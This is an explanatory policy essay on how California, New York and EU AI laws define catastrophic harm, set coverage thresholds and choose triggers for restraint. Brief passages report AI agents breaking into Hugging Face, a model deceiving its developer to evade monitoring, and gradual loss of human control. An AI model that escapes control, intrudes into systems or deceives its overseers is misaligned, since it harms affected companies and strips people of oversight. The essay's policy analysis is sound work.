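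SB 53's narrower definition excludes some disasters. For example, a model running a chemical plant unsupervised might make a mistake that kills 200 people, without anyone making a weapon or the model evading anyone's control. A person who made the same mistake might be guilty of a crime of recklessness or gross negligence, which could be enough for SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act to apply. But apart from cyberattacks, SB 53 covers a model's unsupervised conduct only if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and a mistake is rarely any of those. The comparison with human crime is also awkward because murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and the laws do not explain how to attribute a state of mind to a model.

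A closed list also leaves no room for emergent dangers. SB 1047 addressed this with a final category for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. The EU's approach is much broader. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the Code must always assess four specified risks and are also expected to identify others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes.

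### How much the model must have contributed

Attackers use many tools, so a definition must specify how much of the harm to attribute to the model. An early draft of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, applied only where the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. That test compares what an attacker could do with the model to what the same attacker could do with other tools. A developer could have cited the null result of the laboratory trial with novices to argue that the test was not met.

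The later versions dropped the comparison. The final version of SB 1047 required that the model caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and SB 53 required that the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to it. Neither bill defines "materially". On an ordinary reading, a model could contribute materially to an attack that would have succeeded without it, so these tests are easier to meet than the earlier one.

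The original RAISE Act, by contrast, set three conditions for attributing harm inflicted by a human to a developer. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, reasonable changes to design, security or safety procedures had to be capable of preventing or reducing it, and the human's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The last condition could have defeated the purpose of the law, because a biological attack is not a probable consequence of releasing a model in the everyday sense of "probable". The drafters took a large risk in using this phrase, though a court might have read it more broadly.

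Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amendments removed these conditions. The amendments weakened the duties in New York's law, but they broadened the definition in some ways and narrowed it in others. They broadened it by lowering the number of victims required, adding loss of control as a cause and dropping the strict causal test. They narrowed it by adding the single-incident rule and the exclusions.

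### Public information and other exclusions

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model, because a model adds little by repeating instructions that are already in a library book. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this exclusion was larger than it seemed, because smaller AI models outside the bill were already making nearly all available information accessible to ordinary people. The exclusion would have grown as those models improved, even though the information would have been just as dangerous.

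SB 53 closes this gap because it excludes information only if it is public in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for any broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. The exclusion would cover a recipe copied from a textbook, but probably not a protocol that a model had assembled from fifty scattered papers or a model's diagnosis of one person's failed experiment. That kind of help could matter most to an attacker, so the narrower exclusion is better.

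SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity depends more on who caused the harm than on how severe it is. If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed hundreds of people, the law would not cover those deaths.

### Four test cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to four cases. The breach did too little damage to count as catastrophic harm, so the table shows instead whether it would have been a reportable incident for the developer.

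| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and its copies | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attack on hospitals, directed by criminals | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Breach with little damage | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Thousands of separate harms to chatbot users | Unclear | Possibly | No | Probably |
| Gradual loss of human control | Doubtful | No | No | Possibly |

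Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write malicious software and plan a weekend of attacks on forty hospitals. Sixty patients die, and the damage comes to $700 million. SB 1047 would easily have covered this case, because hospitals are critical infrastructure, the damage exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold, and the bill covered a "series of cyberattacks" for which a model gave precise instructions.

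SB 53's definition seems to miss the kind of misuse that Ball considers most urgent. The sixty deaths exceed the law's threshold, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the gang directed every step. Even if the gang talked its way past a safety filter, the gang rather than the model would have evaded the developer's control. If the gang had left the model to attack on its own, SB 53 would apply, provided that attacks on forty hospitals in one weekend count as a single incident.

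The gap for supervised attacks is smaller in practice than the wording suggests. A developer assessing a model before release cannot know how closely a future criminal will supervise it, so the developer has to consider unsupervised attacks anyway, and a model that can carry those out can usually help with supervised ones. The original RAISE Act had the same gap and a higher casualty threshold, so sixty deaths would meet it only if at least forty other people were seriously injured. The EU definition has neither problem. The Code lists cyber offence without specifying who controls the attack.

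The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did modest damage, which raises the question of whether the law treats such an event as a warning. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but three of its four categories require actual harm. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign spy copied the most capable model in the country, the developer would have nothing to report under this category until someone was injured or killed.

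The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably would not apply. But the investigators rarely found a motive to deceive, and a break-out without deception is probably not a critical safety incident.

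SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered near misses better. Both included critical failures of a developer's technical controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 1047 the incident had to increase the risk of critical harm, whereas under the RAISE Act it had to provide evidence of an increased risk. The RAISE Act's wording suits near misses better, because a model's escape that engineers stop within an hour may not increase the risk but may still reveal a danger nobody had noticed.

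In the EU, the breach clearly involves risks that the Code names. It is less clearly a "serious incident". That term has no numeric threshold, but it requires a serious result, such as one person's death or serious harm to property. An infringement of the EU's fundamental-rights rules also counts, so whether the breach qualifies might depend on whether the stolen datasets contained personal information.

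Suppose that over two years, a popular chatbot gives bad advice to thousands of vulnerable people in separate conversations, and 200 of them die. That is four times SB 53's threshold, but the deaths did not result from a single incident, and probably not from any cause the law lists. The original RAISE Act would have allowed the deaths to be counted together. A prosecutor would still have had to argue that a person who gave the same advice would have committed a crime, and that the users' part in the conversations was not meaningful human intervention. SB 1047 is harder to apply because "mass casualties" usually suggests one event.

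The EU definition fits this case best because it covers public health effects that spread through a model's reach, and the Code lists harmful manipulation. A company could reply that weaker chatbots give equally bad advice, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

It is defensible for an exception to leave out a case in which a chatbot causes 200 deaths. Those deaths are a terrible loss, but lawsuits and corrections to the chatbot can still limit the harm. If those remedies fail, it is better to repair consumer protection law than to widen the exception, because the same failure would affect many products that pose no catastrophic risk.

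**Gradual loss of control.** Over fifteen years, companies and governments let AI systems make more of their decisions about lending, hiring, research and defence. Each step saves money, and anyone who refuses falls behind competitors. Eventually nobody understands the systems well enough to overrule them, and the people who once did the work have retired. On this account, existential risk accumulates, and humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any single dramatic event. This is one route to the outcome that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* described, in which people survive but have only a marginal role in the world.

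SB 53 does not cover gradual loss of control, in which people willingly hand control to AI systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research note that it is one of several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control, but it applies only when a model evades control and a single incident causes large-scale death, injury or damage. SB 1047's category for other grave harms might cover the gradual case, but a court would have to identify which model had caused or enabled the loss, when hundreds of models would have done so together.

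The EU definition comes closest because it refers to society as a whole. But the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models, not to the AI systems that others build with them. A provider could assess its own model carefully and conclude, perhaps correctly, that this model alone changes very little.

Opponents of an exception can argue that light-touch governance handles gradual change well because people have years to notice a problem and reverse it. That is true as long as they can still reverse it, so the disagreement is about whether institutions would notice before their dependence on AI became too hard to undo. Past technologies are an uncertain guide because people still made the decisions about them. Whichever side is right, a legal definition of harm is a poor tool for this problem. To cover gradual change, it would have to include ordinary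 business uses of AI long before they did any measurable harm, which would leave little of the light-touch regime. Limits on delegating particular decisions to AI, such as the use of nuclear weapons, would be easier to write and to keep narrow.

### A fixed number or an open standard

A numeric floor lets a developer's lawyers and a judge start from the same figure, and it stops an agency from treating a lesser harm as a catastrophe because the public is angry about it. An open standard can cover the chemical plant, or a danger nobody has thought of yet, but phrases like "fundamental rights" and "society as a whole" could also take in most complaints people have about AI, from discrimination to the decline of newspapers. This breadth matters less in the EU, where the AI Act also regulates many ordinary uses, than in a country where the definition is supposed to set the limits of an exception.

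Legislators could fix much of what SB 53 misses without adopting an open standard. They could use SB 1047's wording on cyberattacks to cover attacks directed by criminals, without changing the harm threshold. To cover near misses, they could list events that an engineer can recognise without estimating probabilities: someone steals a model's weights, a model leaves a closed test environment, or an agent breaks into another company's systems. These events would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt, and the definition of catastrophic risk would stay the same.

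Unforeseen dangers are harder to define. SB 1047's category for comparable harms is narrower than the EU's standard because it covers only public safety and security and is tied to the harms the bill describes, but developers would still have to guess what a court would consider comparable. That uncertainty is tolerable if the law only requires them to assess a danger and record their findings. A company facing a ban or a heavy fine has a much stronger claim to know beforehand exactly which harms the law covers.

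## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law that defines catastrophic harm also needs a coverage threshold, so that developers, including small start-ups, know whether it applies to them. Ideally, the threshold would cover all the models that could cause a catastrophe and no others. Nobody can measure that danger directly before a model exists, and often nobody can afterwards either, so legislators choose something easier to measure and hope it correlates with the danger.

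The EU, California and New York all start with training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the two states. The EU's legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". A model above the threshold is presumed to have them, but a company can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The states use a fixed threshold but sort developers into two tiers by revenue. According to Gluck, anyone who trains a model above 10^26 must publish a transparency report when releasing it, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework.

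| Threshold | Where it appears | What it is a proxy for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU, 10^25; California and New York, 10^26 | The model's capability | Misses capable models that needed less compute |
| Training cost | SB 1047, $100 million, on top of 10^26 | The developer's resources | Drops models as chips get cheaper |
| Company revenue | California and New York, $500 million, for the upper tier | Ability to bear the cost of compliance | Misses rich laboratories that sell little |
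| Measured capability | EU, as the test behind the presumption | Nothing; it measures ability itself | Tests are noisy and come late |

### The case for training compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training begins. For example, 25,000 rented chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second do 10^19 a second together, so they reach 10^26 operations after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The developer has to plan for that months ahead, so a law can apply while there is still time to take precautions. SB 53 does this by defining frontier developers to include anyone who has started training a model this large.

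A compute threshold also exempts small firms. At $2 per chip per hour, the training run in this example costs about $140 million, more than nearly any start-up or university department can afford. They can tell they are exempt without commissioning any tests.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan point out that no research links the threshold of 10^26 training operations to catastrophic ability. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to proxies in general, since the law uses them constantly, but they argue that this one works only if training compute is the main thing that makes a model capable.

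That assumption began to fail in September 2024, the month of SB 1047's veto, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better when they have more time to think about a question, and a training-compute threshold doesn't count that time. OpenAI later used less training compute for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that OpenAI was short of time and put its effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

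### The threshold and the models of 2026

The best evidence against the 10^26 line comes from Anthropic, a company the line was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that many used far fewer.

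SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that some of its models were above it. But several of the law's duties apply to individual models. It requires a transparency report only for a frontier model, and Gluck notes that it only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller ones. SB 53 could therefore cover a company but not the model that most of its customers use. Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, so little has changed in practice, but a statute was meant to end the reliance on voluntary publication.

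Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check compute. Public estimates had generally been too high, so a regulator who relied on them would have misclassified models.

Whether these models fall below a statute's threshold depends on which training it counts. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original training run. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so SB 53 does not treat the result as a frontier model. If the developer later trains that model for another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version exceeds the threshold. The new version's total would be only 7 × 10^25 under a law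 that counted just the original run, and 2 × 10^25 under a law that treated each release as a new model.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. If the larger model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and the small one with 2 × 10^25, the small model may have much of the larger one's ability at a fifteenth of the compute. But the small model is a new model, so SB 53's wording on modifications probably does not add the larger model's compute to its total. New York's RAISE Act, as passed, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amendments that aligned the act with California's law removed that rule.

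Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. Developers use models to write training data, and training runs crash and restart from a saved copy, so someone has to decide which compute counts. A future model might keep learning after its release, and all the compute used to run it could then count as training. A covered model might also invent a better design for a second model, which would then need too little compute for the law to cover it. Legislators could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and every developer near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the answer that kept it below the threshold.

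### Better algorithms and a fixed number

Even a perfect counting rule would not keep the threshold accurate, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = 10^26 ÷ 6^t.

The costs below assume that chips still rent for $2 an hour.

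| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 |

California's threshold would stop covering new models with this capability almost immediately, and the EU's would stop after about 15 months. This timing depends on the estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year. If it improved only threefold a year, the capability would still need 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, just above the EU's threshold. The sixfold estimate also describes general performance on benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall faster or more slowly.

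The calculation exposes a disagreement about whether the threshold should mark a fixed level of danger or cover only the leading developers, and no single number can do both. To mark a fixed level of danger, legislators would have to lower the threshold every year, and within two or three years it would cover small companies and well-funded university groups. To cover only the leading developers, they would have to raise it whenever the leaders' training runs grow, and accept that the law will stop covering last year's dangerous abilities as they become cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models, and many less important ones, to pass any line drawn in 2025. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the opposite problem came first for at least one leading company.

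### Training cost and company revenue

The drafters of SB 1047 added the $100 million cost test to meet the objection that cheaper chips would eventually bring ordinary models over the compute threshold. The test does prevent that, but it also makes the bill more likely to miss dangerous models. If the rental price of a chip fell from $2 to $1 an hour, the training run in the earlier example would cost $70 million, and the bill would no longer cover the resulting model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

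Revenue is easier to verify than compute or cost because accountants already audit it. A California Assembly committee analysis records that amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford a compliance department, but a poor measure of danger. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, spend all of it on one highly capable model and sell nothing. SB 53 would still treat it as a frontier developer if the model's training passed 10^26 operations, so it would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The civil penalties that Gluck lists also apply only to large developers, so there would be little to enforce the laboratory's remaining duties.

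California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Waiting is reasonable if they expect to notice the risk in time, but it is less reassuring for anyone who accepts the sixfold estimate.

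### Measuring capability directly

Compute, cost and revenue are all imperfect proxies for capability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons for caution about basing a legal threshold on capability itself. Experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to detect them, and those properties may emerge partway through training, when they are hardest to measure. A law that imposed duties only on developers who had found something dangerous would also give developers a reason not to look. Legislators could remove that incentive by requiring every developer to run the tests, but that would include six-person start-ups, and exempting them would require another threshold.

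Tests also become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores can hardly rise above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting them. A law that set its threshold at 90 percent would now put nearly all good models in the same category.

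METR's measure, which has no such ceiling, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If a statute covered models that could handle 24-hour tasks, a judge could not tell from this estimate whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's researchers do not expect the problem to go away soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

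Combining tests helps somewhat. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, so old and new models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. But the index measures general ability, so a specialised biology model could score badly and still help someone make a pathogen. A model with a high score might also have little ability in biology because its developer had removed the relevant training data. Gaps between scores also depend on statistical assumptions, so a ten-point rise need not mean the same increase in ability at every point on the scale.

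Capability tests are more useful for adding individual models to a law's coverage than for setting its outer limit. A regulator should be able to cover any model that demonstrates a clearly dangerous skill, even if it was cheap to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a rule may be reasonable if legislators write it carefully.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare models by their loss at the end of this stage, partly so that they can agree on limits to development. For a test text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

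L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i),

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. Taking exp(−L) turns these figures into a typical probability for the correct token, which rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

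Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve. A developer who found a way to train with a sixth of the compute could produce an equally good base model well below the compute threshold, but the model's loss would be just as low as before. Developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan acknowledges.

He objects that too much now happens after pretraining. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

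| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and left out o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

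OpenAI acknowledges that omitting later advances is one weakness of its measure. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period must have come from later training. The two companies' disagreement is about the future. Pachocki expects the next surprising abilities to come from pretraining.

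Kaplan observes that a low loss indicates a minimum level of capability, but a model with a high loss may still be very capable. A statute could therefore use a low loss to cover a model, but it should never use a high loss to exempt one. Developers could also easily exploit such an exemption by stopping pretraining just short of the loss threshold and making up the difference with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might produce less safe models.

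The figures are also hard to compare between companies. Each company tests on its own data, and OpenAI's numbers come from its internal codebase, which outsiders cannot inspect. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the result. Comparison is possible when they cooperate. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A regulator would need a common test text, kept secret so that nobody could train on it. Even then, a fixed threshold would get harder to interpret over time. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. OpenAI expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in loss will represent larger leaps in ability.

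### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties then extend to all its frontier work, including work unrelated to any particular model. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change constantly and can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. It makes more sense to regulate drugs one at a time, because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory.

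A company can endanger the public without training a large model. It might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. A law that applied to whole companies could also cover the Hugging Face breach. If it used a spending threshold, investigators would not have to establish how many operations OpenAI's internal prototype had used, or whether it counted as a new model.

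A developer could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. Only five to ten American firms were at the frontier when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, so an attempt to evade the threshold would have been fairly obvious.

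Small, capable entrants are a more serious problem. On the sixfold estimate, compute that costs $140 million today would cost $4 million in two years, and a company with a few dozen staff could then build a model that only the largest companies can build now. Developers can also save money by copying those ahead of them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A newcomer that copies may come close to the frontier while spending far less than $1 billion.

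Open-weight models are even harder to cover. Once a developer has published the weights, a hobbyist with no research budget to measure can remove the safeguards or train the model further. The law could impose duties on the original developer before publication, but only if that developer meets the threshold and is within the legislature's jurisdiction. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Like Toner, they doubt that strict controls would work and worry that they would restrict liberty, so they would invest heavily in resilience.

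This makes company-wide coverage a better fit for loss of control than for misuse. If an AI system escapes its developer's control or speeds up AI research dangerously, it will probably happen first at a company with enormous resources, but a terrorist could use any sufficiently capable model, whoever developed it. A legislature worried mainly about biological weapons should therefore not rely on a spending test alone, and could add the capability rule for individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations brings all of a company's risky activities under the law. This would have closed most of the gap in SB 53 that Kaplan's figures revealed, because Anthropic's duties would extend beyond its largest models.

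### Keeping the threshold up to date

California left updates to its legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, but amendments removed that power, according to the Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and can recommend changes, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. New York lets its regulator make rules to carry out the law, though that power may not extend to changing the threshold. The EU goes furthest by letting the Commission both change the compute threshold and designate individual models.

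Letting only elected legislators set the compute threshold prevents an agency from widening the exception on its own, but it makes updates slow. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability will fall by a factor of almost 15 if a legislature takes 18 months to act.

A statute could instead include a formula that lowers the threshold automatically. That is quick and predictable, but any mistake compounds. Suppose legislators assume sixfold annual efficiency gains and the real rate turns out to be threefold. After three years the threshold will be 4.6 × 10^23 operations when it should be 3.7 × 10^24, eight times higher, and the law will cover many harmless developers. A formula tied to the leaders, such as a tenth of the compute in the largest known training run, would keep coverage narrow without requiring predictions of progress. But the law would stop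 covering models with dangerous abilities as such models came to need less compute, and companies would have to disclose figures that most of them keep secret.

Spending and revenue tests need less attention, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. These tests mainly need to be adjusted for inflation.

Legislators could give an agency limited power to change the compute threshold. The agency could raise it freely, since that only releases developers from duties. It could lower it by up to a factor of ten if it published evidence that models trained with less compute had become dangerous, but any larger cut would need a vote by legislators. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold cut would be enough to keep models with that capability covered for about 15 months.

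## Deciding what triggers restraint

A coverage threshold determines which developers a regulator watches, and a trigger determines when those developers have to act. SB 53, for instance, covers a company once it starts training a large enough model, but requires it to report an incident only when one happens. Legislators can tie a trigger to what a model can do, the probability of a disaster, something that has already gone wrong, or the speed of AI research.

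| Trigger | Who usually measures | What they measure | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing | Safeguards, tighter security or restricted access |
| Risk | The developer or a regulator | The probability of a specified harm | Changes until the probability is below a set maximum |
| Event | Whoever discovers the incident | Whether a specified accident or near miss has happened | A report, an investigation or a suspension |
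| Pace | The developer, because the data are internal | How fast models improve, or how much of the research AI does | Closer oversight or a limit on further development |

### Capability triggers and if-then commitments

Company safety frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply stronger safeguards if a model can do a specified dangerous thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers choose these capabilities in advance because they would pose intolerable risks without enough protection. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who is sure that no model will ever help a beginner make a pathogen should expect a commitment about that capability to impose almost no burden, provided the test doesn't give false alarms.

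Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, for non-novel weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred.

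At the lower threshold, Anthropic filters dangerous requests, makes exceptions for vetted users, keeps looking for ways around its filters and protects the model against theft. At the higher threshold, it would extend protections at least this strong to more uses of the model. It would also identify the most likely routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it decided that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had still not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in the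 16 hours allowed without the model. But no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. If no threshold is set beforehand, a rise from 8.4 days to 15 looks modest, and so would the same proportional rise, to 27 days, in the next model. A company could accept a large total increase this way without ever identifying a step that called for restraint.

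Anthropic does not fix the number. It stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and because its best tests kept changing. A fixed test lets outsiders hold the company to a standard, but it can also force the company to act on a measure its own scientists no longer trust.

The consequences of reaching a threshold have also become less strict. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone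 from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead in the most dangerous capabilities and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

A legal trigger would partly answer the executive's objection, because it would bind every covered American developer at once, though not foreign ones.

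### Risk triggers

Regulators in older industries often start from a maximum acceptable probability of harm. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. In aviation, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should happen no more than about once per billion flight hours.

Nobody tests an aircraft for a billion hours. Engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the results. If an aircraft crashes only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the probability of a crash is

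(1/1,000)³ = one in a billion per hour.

AI developers have no established failure rates that they could multiply to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Three safeguards built on similar models may all fail for the same reason, and an attacker will search for a request that defeats all of them. Measuring the risk from operating experience would take too long. By a common rule of thumb, after n years without a disaster, people can be 95 percent confident that the annual risk is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year would therefore take about 30,000 years of safe operation. Running thousands of copies of a model at once wouldn't shorten that time much, because the copies share the same flaws.

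Companies therefore describe the risk in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A regulator can't compare "low" with a legal maximum, but outsiders can examine the argument behind it. METR did so in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. A law could require developers to make this kind of argument and let someone else decide whether it was good enough.

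A maximum probability can also help legislators set a capability threshold. Suppose they will accept a one in 1,000 annual chance that a model enables an engineered pandemic, and experts think that ten groups a year would try to cause one. The model can then add no more than about one in 10,000 to each group's chance of success. Both inputs are guesses, but publishing them would let people dispute them, which is harder with a threshold that refers only to "significant" help.

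### Event triggers

With an event trigger, regulators can act after a specified event without forecasting the risk. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, without having to agree on the probability of a third. For AI, the event could be the theft of a model's weights or a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI chose to deactivate the prototype responsible for most of that attack. Under an event trigger, a less willing company would have had to stop using such a model until investigators had examined it.

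It is hard to decide how serious the event must be. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems checked more than a billion decisions by its internal AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Treating each one as an incident would overwhelm the regulator with reports, but acting only after deaths would mean ignoring the most useful warnings. An agent's entry into another company's systems is a better trigger because it is rare and fairly easy to recognise.

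Event triggers, like coverage rules based on capability, can discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic rechecked its old tests after OpenAI's disclosure, but a company might not do so if each intrusion it found led to a suspension. Legislators can weaken this disincentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, but only if someone can uncover what a company has hidden.

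Without an agreed trigger, people argue after an event about how to respond. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* presents as a response to the year's hacking incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. An event trigger would have settled at least the first steps in advance, but such a trigger is of little use against a disaster that comes without a smaller one first.

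### Pace triggers

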